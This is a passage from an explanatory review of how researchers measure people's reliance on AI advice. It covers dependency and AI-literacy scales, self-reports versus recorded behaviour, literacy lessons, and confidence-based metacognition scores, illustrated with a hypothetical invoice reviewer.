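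Lau and colleagues tested for socially desirable answers by giving 290 people a separate questionnaire with statements too virtuous to be true of most people, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone". Agreement with these statements correlated at only 0.01 with scores on the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, which suggests that people's general tendency to flatter themselves has little effect on their scores. But someone who admits to disliking people might still want to seem careful with AI. Participants also had nothing to gain from faking a high score, unlike job applicants.

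### Similar names, different properties

Two other scales show why an employer should read a scale's items before relying on its name. The first is the Reliance on Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Scale (RAIM), which has 15 items and was tested on representative samples of Polish adults. *Development and Validation of the Reliance on Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Scale* distinguishes a technological from a "social-holistic" dimension of reliance. Scores were stable over two weeks, with correlations of 0.91 for the technological dimension and 0.83 for the social-holistic one.

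RAIM's technological dimension correlated at 0.71 with a short questionnaire on attitudes to AI, and its social-holistic dimension at −0.66. So RAIM seems to measure something close to an attitude. A patient could have a strong attitude to medical AI without ever having accepted or rejected its advice, and the correlations don't show what such a patient would do if the advice were wrong.

The Generative AI Dependency Scale, which Goh and colleagues published in 2025, is closer to an addiction questionnaire. Its three dimensions are preoccupation with AI, negative consequences and withdrawal. One item reads, "I get frustrated or irritable when I am unable to use generative AI". Verí reports an alpha of at least 0.92 and a test-retest ICC of 0.87, but treats dependency as a harmful pattern of use rather than a measure of skilled reliance.

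People can depend on an AI and still check its work. Someone might be irritable whenever the AI is offline, because their work takes twice as long, and still catch most of its errors. In the studies by Lau and colleagues, dependency correlated at −0.01 with critical thinking in AI use in one sample and at 0.19 in another. If dependency meant uncritical reliance, both correlations should have been clearly negative.

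Some scales combine different properties in a single score. A scale by Zhang, Leng and Xu includes both "I often copy the content generated by GAI without any changes" and an item about discomfort when AI is not allowed. *Development and Validation of ChatGPT Reliance Scale* defines reliance as "a degree of dependence". By that definition, someone who uses ChatGPT often and well relies on it more than someone who uses it rarely and badly, so a low score is not evidence of good judgement.

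### Why reports and behaviour diverge

Even an honest person may not remember how often they checked. If the hospital asks Ana about last month, she has to reconstruct hundreds of routine decisions. She will probably remember the day she caught an absurd mistake better than the many labels she accepted without checking. One person in *Looks Fine to Me* recalled that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. Memories like this could lead people to overestimate how much they check.

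Researchers can avoid relying on people's reports of their checking by recording what they do. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was right on half of them, while a browser extension recorded which web pages they opened. The researchers chose recording over asking participants after each question because repeated questions might tire them and some might not disclose every source. They also describe an earlier study's yes-or-no reports of outside searching as noisy. Recording has limits too, since participants knew about the extension, could delete pages from its list and may have opened pages without reading them.

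People may also be unaware of what influences them. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a neutral chatbot and others a warm one that used emojis and called each question "amazing". When the chatbot was wrong, participants with the warm version agreed with it more often than those with the neutral one. Anyone who didn't notice this influence could not report it, even if they answered honestly.

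People also mean different things by checking. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that some earlier studies describe looking over data by eye as a successful check, while others describe it as a source of overconfidence in wrong results. Two programmers could both truthfully agree that they "often check AI content" even if one runs tests and the other glances at the output.

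More checking also doesn't always lead to better answers. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. The researchers had chosen questions with misleading search results, so the finding may not apply to easier questions. Still, even an accurate report of how much people checked may be a poor guide to whether their answers are right. Conversely, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) points out that a correct final decision is only indirect evidence that someone was sceptical or checked anything.

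Questionnaires usually ask about habits, while experiments observe behaviour on one occasion. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) distinguishes a person's general thinking traits from their vigilance towards a particular claim at a particular moment. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* adjusted their checking to the stakes, their time, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. A doctor who carefully checks an AI's advice about patients may not check its answers in a paid online survey about trivia. Her questionnaire answers could therefore describe her habits accurately but fail to predict what she does in the survey.

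### When asking is the better method

The same point can be turned into an argument for questionnaires. If behaviour varies a lot from one occasion to the next, a single experiment is a poor measure of anyone's habits too. Suppose a report of checking correlates at 0.15 with checking in any one session, and checking in one session correlates at 0.20 with checking in another. The correlation between the report and a person's average over 20 sessions would then be

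0.15 × √(20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.20)) ≈ 0.31

These figures are only assumptions, but they show how a self-report could predict someone's usual behaviour twice as well as their behaviour on one afternoon.

Some evidence suggests that people have habits in how they check AI answers. Yazan and colleagues found that some participants always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Whether participants checked depended more on their prior views of chatbots than on the properties of the answer. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied how 810 people's decision-making styles related to their use of AI while they sorted food facts from myths. People more inclined to leave decisions to others sought and followed the AI's suggestions more, and spent less time reading its explanations. More vigilant people, who tend to gather information thoroughly before deciding, spent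 longer on the explanations.

So general tendencies that have nothing to do with AI can be related to how people use it. But as with trust, people who follow more of an AI's suggestions don't necessarily follow the right ones.

Self-report is easiest to justify when researchers can't easily stage the work they want to study. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) contrasts the single recommendation of a classic experiment with everyday chatbot use, where people rephrase questions, refine answers and combine parts of several responses. A student may write an essay this way over three weeks on a phone, a laptop and a library computer. A laboratory task would leave out most of this process, and recording all of it would be intrusive.

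Asking people can also reveal reasons that a recording would miss. Hossain and Nawmi interviewed a student who limited their AI use because of a disputed accusation of misconduct. In a recording, this student would look like one who avoided AI to practise writing. A teacher would want to respond to the two students differently, and could only tell them apart by asking.

Where some recording is possible, employers and researchers could combine it with asking people about their checking. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking whether people click on an AI's sources and ask follow-up questions. The hospital could ask Ana at the end of each day how many original invoices she had opened, then compare her answers with the computer's log for a few of those days. This would rely much less on her memory than a question about her habits, and it would test her reports directly. Lau and colleagues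 asked people about their checking in a task but didn't record it, while Yazan and colleagues recorded it but didn't ask for a count, so neither group could make this comparison.

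## Does AI literacy predict well-calibrated reliance?

The hospital could also test what Ana knows about AI, but there is little evidence so far that reviewers who understand how AI systems learn and fail are better at judging when to doubt them. People's ratings of their own AI literacy are almost unrelated to what they know, and no study appears to have compared scores on an AI knowledge test with RAIR, RSR or d′. Short lessons about AI seem to make people more wary of its output, but it is less clear that they help people tell right output from wrong.

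### Self-ratings and knowledge tests

Most AI literacy scales ask people to rate themselves. Verí takes Lintner's 2024 systematic review as a baseline. The review found 16 scales, of which 13 used self-report and only three scored people's performance. Nobody had examined the measurement error of any of the 16, or whether they worked equally well in different cultures.

The Meta AI Literacy Scale, one of the best-known self-ratings, is made up of separate modules (Carolus, Koch and colleagues, 2023, *MAILS*). *Meta-Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale* (Koch and Carolus, 2024) presents a ten-item short form, on which people rate each ability from 0 to 10. Two other self-ratings are SNAIL, which covers technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use, and AILS, which has 12 items on awareness, use, evaluation and ethics.

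One item on the short MAILS is "I can prevent an AI from influencing me in my decisions." The item resembles a measure of reliance but doesn't account for whether the AI is right. Carla, who never looks at the AI's labels, could honestly give herself a 10, although her RAIR is 0.

Knowledge tests of AI literacy use questions with right answers. The test that Hornberger and colleagues published in 2023 has 30 multiple-choice questions and a sorting task, and *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test* presents a shorter version. The AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS) has 51 questions. In one, from *Items in the AICOS Long Version*, people pick which of four applications does not use AI, and the right answer is a chatbot that answers predefined questions.

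*GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) presents the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test, developed for university students. The test more closely resembles the situations in which people rely on AI. One question describes an AI's summary of a research paper, and students choose what to do next. Two of the options are to accept the summary and to check it against the paper.

| Instrument | Type | Items | Alpha |
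|---|---|---|---|
| MAILS, short form | Self-rating | 10 | 0.77 |
| Hornberger test | Knowledge test | 31 | 0.82 |
| AICOS | Knowledge test | 51 | 0.83 |
| AICOS, short form | Knowledge test | 12 | 0.71 |
| GLAT | Knowledge test | 20 | 0.80 |

The alphas of the knowledge tests are more convincing than those of many questionnaires. AICOS has an alpha of 0.83 with 51 items, which implies that two of its questions correlate at only about 0.09 on average, so they can hardly be paraphrases of one another. But GLAT is most precise for people with below-average knowledge, so it is better at identifying beginners than at ranking experts.

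The answers can also go out of date. One AICOS question is about how to find out whether an online assistant is a human or an AI. The answer scored as correct is to make an ironic remark, on the grounds that humans understand irony better. Someone who knows how well current chatbots handle irony might lose a mark. Another question describes hallucinations as "nonsensical or grammatically incorrect words or sentences". The more dangerous hallucinations are fluent but false, so a reviewer who looked for bad grammar would miss them.

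### How far self-ratings match test scores

In *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) gave 514 German-speaking adults the AICOS knowledge test mentioned earlier, the short MAILS self-rating scale and 12 questions from two older knowledge tests. AICOS scores correlated at 0.58 with scores on the older questions but at only 0.04 with the self-ratings. The 0.58 may be slightly inflated because AICOS took some of its questions from the same two tests, and because the researchers chose the 12 questions so that others in their pool covered similar content.

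Correcting for random error raises the correlation only from 0.04 to 0.05, so random error can't explain why it is so low. Differences in content may be part of the reason, since the short MAILS also covers handling frustration with AI, for example. Markus and colleagues had expected a low correlation and count it as evidence of discriminant validity for their test. But it also suggests that the self-rating is a poor measure of what people know.

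Verí pooled this result with two others in a meta-analysis in September 2026:

| Self-rating | Knowledge test | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAILS | Hornberger test | 120 | 0.21 |
| MAILS, short form | AICOS | 514 | 0.04 |
| MAILS, short form | AICOS, short form | 2,131 | 0.05 |

The pooled correlation between self-ratings and test scores was 0.055, with a 95 percent interval from −0.047 to 0.156. At 0.055, if two people were picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating would also have the higher test score about 52 percent of the time. At the top of the interval, the figure would be only 55 percent.

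The interval is wide for a total of 2,765 people because the method allows for differences between studies, which are hard to estimate from only three studies. A simpler method gives an interval from 0.018 to 0.092, which excludes zero. It is therefore unclear from these data whether the relationship is slightly positive or absent.

The meta-analysis has two further weaknesses. All three studies come from one research programme and use some version of MAILS, so the result may not hold for SNAIL or AILS. The largest study, which has 77 percent of the weight, also reports a correlation of 0.05 with a p-value of 0.11, but with 2,131 people the p-value should be about 0.02. Verí could not resolve the mismatch and kept the reported correlation and sample size.

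The mismatch probably matters little. A p-value of 0.11 would fit a correlation of 0.05 in about 1,000 people, or about 0.035 in all 2,131. Weighting the three studies by sample size would give a pooled correlation of about 0.06 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. The dependence on one research programme is a more serious problem. Another group's study of 288 teachers, which Verí analysed separately, reported 12 correlations between parts of a self-rating and parts of a knowledge test. These correlations were higher but still weak, ranging from 0.07 to 0.24.

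Careless reading may add some error to self-ratings. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people answered eight questions about their AI literacy, including one worded negatively. Fifteen people clearly agreed that they are "never alert" to privacy and security issues when using AI. Some may have meant it, but others probably overlooked the "never". The item correlated at only 0.19 with the sum of the other seven items.

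Self-ratings can also rise without any sign of new knowledge. *Fluency Without Evidence* (Zahra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed students in two graduate courses who used an AI that was supposed to question their reasoning instead of giving answers. Their self-ratings on MAILS rose over the semester, but scores on three knowledge questions in one of the courses did not change. This is weak evidence, because only 20 students took part and the three questions covered the course material, not AI. But it illustrates the risk of judging a training programme by how much participants think they have learned.

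### Do people who know more rely better?

Jin and colleagues tested whether GLAT predicts how well people work with an AI. They had 83 students with backgrounds in medicine, nursing and other health fields interpret charts of how nurses worked together in a simulation, first alone, then with new data and a chatbot's help. Each time, the students wrote a short response and answered six multiple-choice questions.

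The researchers then used four measures to predict the score with AI help. The coefficients show how many standard deviations that score changed for each standard deviation of the predictor:

| Predictor | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at reading charts (test) | 0.32 | 0.004 |
| GLAT | 0.22 | 0.040 |
| Score without AI | 0.10 | 0.367 |
| Self-rated ChatGPT literacy | −0.16 | 0.118 |

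The GLAT result is some of the best evidence that an AI knowledge test predicts how well people perform with AI. But its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.43, so the effect could be close to zero. The outcome also measures performance rather than reliance. A student could have done well by asking the chatbot better questions, rejecting its mistakes or reading the charts without it.

General ability could also explain the result. The researchers controlled for students' scores without AI, but those scores barely predicted their scores with AI, perhaps because such a short task is a noisy measure of skill. If so, the control removed little of the difference in ability between students, and GLAT scores may partly reflect the remaining difference.

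In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) measured reliance directly. Fifty students first rated their AI literacy on four items covering basic principles, suitable uses, risks and prompting. They then worked through 14 programming problems, each with an AI suggestion they could follow or ignore. Eight suggestions were correct and six contained deliberate errors.

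The students' ratings of themselves on AI did not correlate significantly with over-reliance or under-reliance. Self-ratings can be useful, though, because the students' ratings of their programming knowledge correlated with appropriate reliance (0.37) and under-reliance (−0.44).

The study is too small to rule out a modest effect of AI literacy. With 50 people, a correlation has to be about 0.28 or larger to be statistically significant, and each person's over-reliance score is noisy because it is based on only six wrong suggestions. The study also measured AI literacy through self-ratings, so it doesn't show whether students who scored well on a test such as AICOS or GLAT would have relied on the AI more appropriately.

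In the same study, more specific self-ratings correlated more strongly with over-reliance. After the task, students answered four questions about how they had used the AI, such as whether they had accepted suggestions without understanding them. Their answers correlated at 0.36 with measured over-reliance. Kopka and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared trust scales, where questions closer to the actual decision predicted it better than general ones.

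Some studies find that people who know more about AI treat it differently, but they may differ only in how much of its advice they accept. In a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar" with it. The familiar clinicians could have caught more errors, or they could have rejected more good recommendations. Verí describes a survey of 800 internet users in Israel in which people who knew more about how to judge AI's claims trusted generative AI less. These people could likewise be better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or only less willing to accept answers in general.

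### What lessons about AI change

Experiments that teach some people about AI and compare them with others can show more than correlations. In an early experiment from 2021, Chiang and Yin found that a short text warning participants that an AI performs worse on data unlike what it has seen before significantly reduced over-reliance. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel reported that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

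A later experiment had a less encouraging result. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school students to read one of two texts about ChatGPT. One explained how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, while the other only introduced it and described its strengths. All the students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

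Students who had read the full text accepted 49 percent of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 37 percent of the right suggestions, compared with 19 percent, a significant difference. If each decision to accept or reject counts equally, the students who had learned more about ChatGPT made the right choice 57 percent of the time and the others 62 percent.

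The students who read the full text nevertheless felt that they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. If the researchers had relied on these ratings, they would have concluded that the lesson worked.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tried a longer lesson with more practice. In a two-hour workshop at a French middle school, pupils learned how language models work and fail, then practised judging answers and improving their questions to the AI. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which they could use or replace. Half the prompts left out important information, but the pupils didn't know this.

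Choosing a prompt is not the same as accepting an answer, but researchers can score it in the same way. A pupil should accept the good prompts and reject the poor ones. Applying the signal detection formulas to the average acceptance rates in both experiments gives these values:

| Experiment | Group | Good accepted | Bad accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's suggestions (Puppart and Aru) | Introduction only | 81% | 56% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
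| | Full text | 63% | 49% | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| Suggested prompts (Clerc and colleagues) | No workshop | 79% | 67% | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| | Workshop | 74% | 52% | 0.62 | −0.35 |

In both experiments, the groups that had learned more about AI accepted less overall. Discrimination was lower after the text and higher after the workshop, but neither change is well established. The text experiment was very small, and the workshop's effect did not differ significantly between good and poor prompts.

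The clearest effect of the workshop was on follow-up questions. After accepting a poor prompt, pupils who had attended asked another question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. Their final scores were also somewhat better. However, the school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, and 27 pupils who attended missed the test. The workshop also taught this kind of checking, so the result may reflect practice more than knowledge of AI.

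Clerc and colleagues also gave pupils a questionnaire on how they viewed and used AI. The answers did not robustly predict how the pupils behaved or how well they did. However, an earlier study with similar tasks had found that pupils with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling good prompts from poor ones.

Simply telling people to be sceptical doesn't seem to help. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with an AI that gradually got worse. Calls for scepticism did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

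But education can also make people more cautious specifically in riskier situations. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to see an animation, a set of images or neither. In riskier health scenarios, people who saw the animation rated their intention to ask ChatGPT at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 in the control group. In lower-risk scenarios, the two groups' intentions did not differ measurably. A good lesson should produce this kind of selective caution, but the study measured whether people intended to ask ChatGPT, not whether they followed its answers.

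### Knowing that AI fails and knowing where

A lesson can improve someone's knowledge and still make their decisions worse. Suppose a course correctly teaches Ana that AI systems often make mistakes, but not which invoices her system misreads. She becomes warier, and her acceptance bias moves from −0.77 to −0.30, while her d′ stays at 0.77. In the bell-curve model, she now catches about 11 of the 20 wrong labels instead of 7, but she also overrides about 20 of the 80 right ones instead of 10. Her final accuracy falls from 77 to 71 percent.

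Knowing where the system tends to make errors would help her much more. Suppose that 20 of the 100 invoices are foreign and that 12 of the AI's 20 errors are among them, because the system learned mostly from domestic ones. If Ana knew this, she could accept every domestic label and override every foreign one. She would get 72 + 12 = 84 invoices right without reading any of them, compared with 80 if she accepted every label. General knowledge of AI could lead her to ask what data the system learned from, but it wouldn't give her the answer.

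People also don't always use what they know. Someone who answers the GLAT question correctly knows to check an AI's summary against the original paper, but may not do so when busy. Markus and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge is often only weakly related to behaviour, and they call for measures of how people actually use AI. Knowledge may also make people overconfident. In a study described in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, AI-literate people overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

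AI literacy might matter more when a system is new to its user. Over a year with one system and regular feedback from audits, Ana could learn which invoices it misreads even if she knew nothing about machine learning. When the hospital replaces the system, much of that experience no longer helps, and she has to rely on general principles, such as expecting more errors on unusual invoices. The early experiment by Chiang and Yin fits this idea, since it warned people about unfamiliar data and so gave them a reason to doubt the AI in particular cases.

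A new AI system may fail in ways that principles learned from older ones don't cover, and someone who learned about AI a few years ago may be confidently wrong about what AI can do now. In a US Navy robotics course that Verí describes, a scenario modelled on the job revealed more about trainees' applied AI literacy than general tests did. This suggests that knowledge of AI may be most useful when it is tied to a particular kind of work.

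Researchers could test these ideas by giving people a knowledge test, then a long series of decisions with an unfamiliar AI and feedback after each one. If literacy helps mainly with new systems, its correlation with d′ should be highest at the start and shrink as everyone learns where the AI fails. The researchers would also have to measure education and skill at the task. In the AICOS study, people with a university degree averaged 31 correct answers and the others 27, so a link between AI literacy and good reliance could partly reflect education.

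## Can metacognition in work with AI be measured?

Ana could know a lot about AI without knowing much about her own mistakes. If she knew which invoices she tends to misread, she could better judge when to let the AI decide. Researchers can measure this self-knowledge by comparing how confident people are with whether their answers are correct, but the scores seem to change too much from day to day to describe one person well. Several questionnaires also ask people how they think when they work with AI, but no study appears to have shown that people who score high on them are better at knowing when they are wrong.

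### When Ana should defer

Suppose Ana labels an invoice valid, the AI labels it fraudulent, and Ana is 70 percent sure of her answer. There are only two labels, so either she or the AI must be right. If *p* is her chance of being right on such an invoice, *q* is the AI's, and their errors are unrelated, the probability that she is the one who is right is

*p*(1 − *q*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

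This is more than one half only if *p* is larger than *q*. Ana should therefore keep her answer when she is more likely to be right than the AI. Her confidence is an estimate of only her own chance of being right, so she also needs to estimate the AI's.

Suppose again that the AI is right on 90 percent of domestic invoices and 40 percent of foreign ones. If Ana is 70 percent sure about a domestic invoice and the AI disagrees, she has a 21 percent chance of being right and should defer. If she is equally sure about a foreign invoice and the AI disagrees, she has a 78 percent chance of being right and should keep her answer. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl, 2026) found that people who are better at inferring what the AI knows work better with it, although they are no better at solving problems alone.

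The AI can supply some of the missing information by reporting its confidence. In the theoretical model of *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), an AI helps people more if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, even when its accuracy stays the same. The paper also considers cases where a less accurate AI with more informative confidence would be the better partner.

Some researchers use "metacognitive sensitivity" for both kinds of judgement. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examines whether, when the person and the AI disagree, the person's view prevails more often if the AI is wrong than if it is right. The paper treats this pattern as a behavioural sign of metacognitive sensitivity. But Ana could produce the same pattern by overriding the AI on every foreign invoice, without any insight into her own errors. It is clearer to reserve the term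 for insight into one's own errors.

### What the questionnaires ask

In 2025 Sidra and Mason published two questionnaires for people who work with generative AI, the Collaborative AI Literacy Scale and the Collaborative AI Metacognition Scale. The metacognition scale has 11 items. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) gave a version of it to American workers, who rated how often they do what each item describes, from 1 ("never") to 7 ("always").

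Some items cover planning, such as "I consider what information the AI needs to perform the task" and one on how to divide the work. Others cover checking one's own thinking for bias or learning from errors. In the item closest to reliance, people report how often they review their thinking to make sure they aren't accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendation too quickly. Including both mistakes is a strength, since few questionnaire items do. But the item measures only how often people say they reconsider, not whether they then choose correctly.

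The scale's alpha was 0.86 in the study by Kewenig and colleagues. With 11 items, this implies an average correlation of about 0.36 between items, so the items are related but don't just repeat one another.

The same study offers a little evidence beyond questionnaires. Its 297 participants each wrote two work proposals with an AI's help, and a language model graded them on a scale from 1 to 4. The main analysis included answers to two of Sidra and Mason's items:

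| Item | Expected change in grade for answering 7 instead of 1 | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about what information to give the AI | +0.04 | −0.09 to 0.17 |
| Reviewing one's thinking before accepting or rejecting advice | −0.02 | −0.14 to 0.10 |

Grades had a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the intervals rule out a large benefit but not a modest one. The result is also weak evidence about the scale as a whole, because it covers two of 11 items and the analysis included other questions with similar content. The grades were also a poor measure, because only about 18 percent of the variation the analysis left unexplained was between people. Two proposals by the same person therefore differed almost as much as two proposals by different people. Even people's ratings of their own writing skill did not predict their grades. A well-written proposal also doesn't show whether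 its author rejected the AI's mistakes.

Other researchers have built similar questionnaires. In *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning*, Benazet i Montobbio, Rotter and Hernández-Leo (2026) gave 126 students an AI version of the Metacognitive Awareness Inventory, a well-known questionnaire from 1994. Only two of the AI version's six parts are about metacognition. The others cover attitudes to AI, its use, knowledge of it and feelings of control, so an average over all 29 questions would partly measure enthusiasm for AI. The paper defines metacognitive awareness as students' *perceived* understanding of their own thinking, which is what a questionnaire can measure.

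*The Strategic Prompting Scale (SPS) for Measuring Metacognitive Regulation in Human–AI Interaction* (Suriano and Plebe, 2026) presents a 15-item scale that covers how people plan, adapt and evaluate their prompts. *Measuring human metacognition in GPT-assisted cognition* (Varghese and Sharma, 2026) presents another for people who use GPT models. *Human-Centered AI Metacognition* used a new nine-item scale alongside Sidra and Mason's scale and the short MAILS. All three are self-ratings, so agreement among them would show that people describe themselves consistently, but not that they do so accurately.

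Metacognitive habits may matter at work. FM magazine's *Want to innovate using gen AI?* describes research led by Tulane University in which employees with certain "metacognitive strategies" gained more creative benefit from AI. But creative work often has no right answer, so this finding can't show whether these employees knew when to trust the AI.

### Scoring confidence against right answers

Behavioural measures need a series of questions with known answers. After answering each question, the person rates how likely they are to be right. Researchers can calculate several scores from these ratings, and two people who match on one score can differ widely on another.

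Suppose Eva and Finn each judge 100 invoices without an AI. Half of the invoices are fraudulent, and each reviewer correctly judges 40 of the fraudulent ones and 40 of the valid ones. They rate their confidence in each judgment as either 90 percent ("sure") or 70 percent ("unsure").

| | Eva | Finn |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 80 |
| Right answers marked "sure" | 50 | 44 |
| Wrong answers marked "sure" | 5 | 11 |
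| Average confidence | 81% | 81% |
| Overconfidence | 1 point | 1 point |
| Area under the confidence curve | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| meta-d′ ÷ d′ | 0.95 | 0 |

The simplest score is overconfidence:

overconfidence = average confidence − percentage of right answers

A negative result means underconfidence. Both reviewers are almost perfectly calibrated by this measure, but only Eva's confidence indicates how likely she is to be right. She is right 91 percent of the time when she is sure and 67 percent when she is unsure. Finn is right 80 percent of the time whether he is sure or not.

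The area under the confidence curve (AUC) shows this difference. It is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer of theirs than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information, and 1 means that it separates right from wrong perfectly. Eva was more confident in the right answer in 47 percent of such pairs and equally confident in both answers in 44 percent, so her AUC is 0.47 + 0.44/2, or 0.69.

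This difference affects how much an AI can help them. Suppose the AI is right on 80 percent of invoices, whether the reviewer is sure or unsure. Each reviewer keeps their own answer when sure and takes the AI's when unsure. Eva gets 50 + 0.8 × 45 = 86 invoices right, and Finn gets 44 + 0.8 × 45 = 80. They are equally skilled, use the same rule and follow the AI equally often, but only Eva does better than she would alone.

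A person's confidence can also be informative even if they are badly overconfident. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), which applies these measures to language models, describes someone who is 99 percent confident in wrong answers. If this person were slightly more confident in every right answer, their AUC would be 1. An employer who knew this could learn to treat 99 percent as a warning, but Finn's ratings would be useless to anyone.

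The AUC also has a weakness, because it tends to be higher on easier tasks. In the bell-curve model of signal detection, a person who uses all the information they have about each invoice when rating their confidence would have an AUC of about 0.58 on a task where they are right 60 percent of the time, and 0.76 where they are right 80 percent of the time. (Eva's is lower than 0.76 mainly because she used only two levels of confidence.) The more skilled of two candidates will therefore usually appear to have better metacognition as well.

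Researchers designed meta-d′ to remove this advantage. It takes three steps:

1. They calculate an ordinary d′ for the task itself, which here means telling fraudulent invoices from valid ones. (The d′ for reliance measured how well people tell right advice from wrong.) For both reviewers it is z(0.80) − z(0.20), or about 1.68.

2. They work out what d′ an ideal observer, who puts all available information into the confidence ratings, would need in order to produce the person's actual ratings. This is meta-d′. For Eva it is about 1.60 and for Finn it is 0.

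3. They divide meta-d′ by d′. A ratio of 1 means that the person's confidence uses all the information behind their answers, and a lower ratio means that some of it was lost. The ratio can be above 1 if people notice mistakes after answering.

### Scores for one person

Eva's AUC is imprecise even with 100 invoices because it depends on only 20 wrong answers. Its standard error is about 0.055, which gives a 95 percent interval from 0.58 to 0.80. A shorter test can be nearly useless for measuring individuals. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment on AI assistants in which 704 people took a final test scored from 0 to 6. About 300 of them had no calculable AUC because they answered everything right or everything wrong.

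For the others, the average AUC was around 0.7 and the standard deviation between people was almost 0.3. Most of that spread could be due to chance. If someone with a true AUC of 0.75 gets three answers right and three wrong, the standard error is about 0.22. Chance would then account for at least 60 percent of the variance in these scores, so their reliability would be 0.40 at best. The low reliability didn't matter much for the experiment, which compared groups. It found no significant difference in AUC between people who had worked without an AI and people who had worked with one, with or without feedback on their metacognition.

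Longer tests solve only part of the problem. In a 2025 article in *Nature Communications*, the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev compared 17 measures of metacognitive ability. All were valid in that they responded to real changes in how informative confidence was. They also had very high split-half reliability, but most had poor test-retest reliability. If the hospital tested Ana on a Monday, it might measure her metacognition precisely that day and still not know how good it would be a month later.

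Rahnev also found that many of the measures depended strongly on how well people did the task. This matters because ratios such as meta-d′ ÷ d′ are used to measure metacognition separately from skill. Rahnev concluded that no measure is perfect and that the best choice depends on the experiment.

It is also unclear whether a score from one kind of task applies to another. Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, describe an active debate about whether metacognitive ability is general or tied to particular subjects, with evidence for both views. If it is tied to subjects, the hospital could not use a general knowledge quiz with confidence ratings to find out whether Ana knows when she has misread an invoice.

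### Overestimating oneself and overestimating the result

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested the link between self-assessment and reliance in 249 participants, who solved logic problems with an AI's advice. People who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. The formula for deferring explains why, since someone who overestimates their *p* will keep too many wrong answers. A tutorial helped these people judge themselves more accurately and rely on the AI more appropriately, but it may have made reliance worse among people who had underestimated themselves. If so, a hospital would need to know whether each reviewer overestimates or underestimates their own performance before training them.

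With chatbots, people may instead overestimate what they and the AI achieve together. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from a law school admission test and let them use an AI. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), participants scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their performance by about four points. Fernandes and colleagues found the same pattern among 452 more people.

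The weakest performers in this kind of task usually overestimate themselves most, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when people used AI. One explanation is that weak and strong solvers submitted similar answers because many answers came from the same AI. If so, an employer would struggle to tell from either the results or the self-assessments who understood the problems.

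The finding mentioned earlier that AI-literate people overestimated their performance more comes from this study. It doesn't necessarily mean that knowing about AI harms metacognition, because Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with SNAIL, on which people rate themselves. Someone who thinks highly of their abilities in general will tend to rate both their knowledge of AI and their test performance highly. Separating these explanations would require a knowledge test such as AICOS.

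The overestimate also lacks a fair comparison, because the people without AI were an earlier sample, not a randomly assigned control group. People often misjudge their scores even without AI, and the direction of the error varies. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people underestimated their scores. The average gap was 0.93 points for those who had worked without AI and 0.53 for those who had used AI alone, though the experiment's five groups did not differ significantly.

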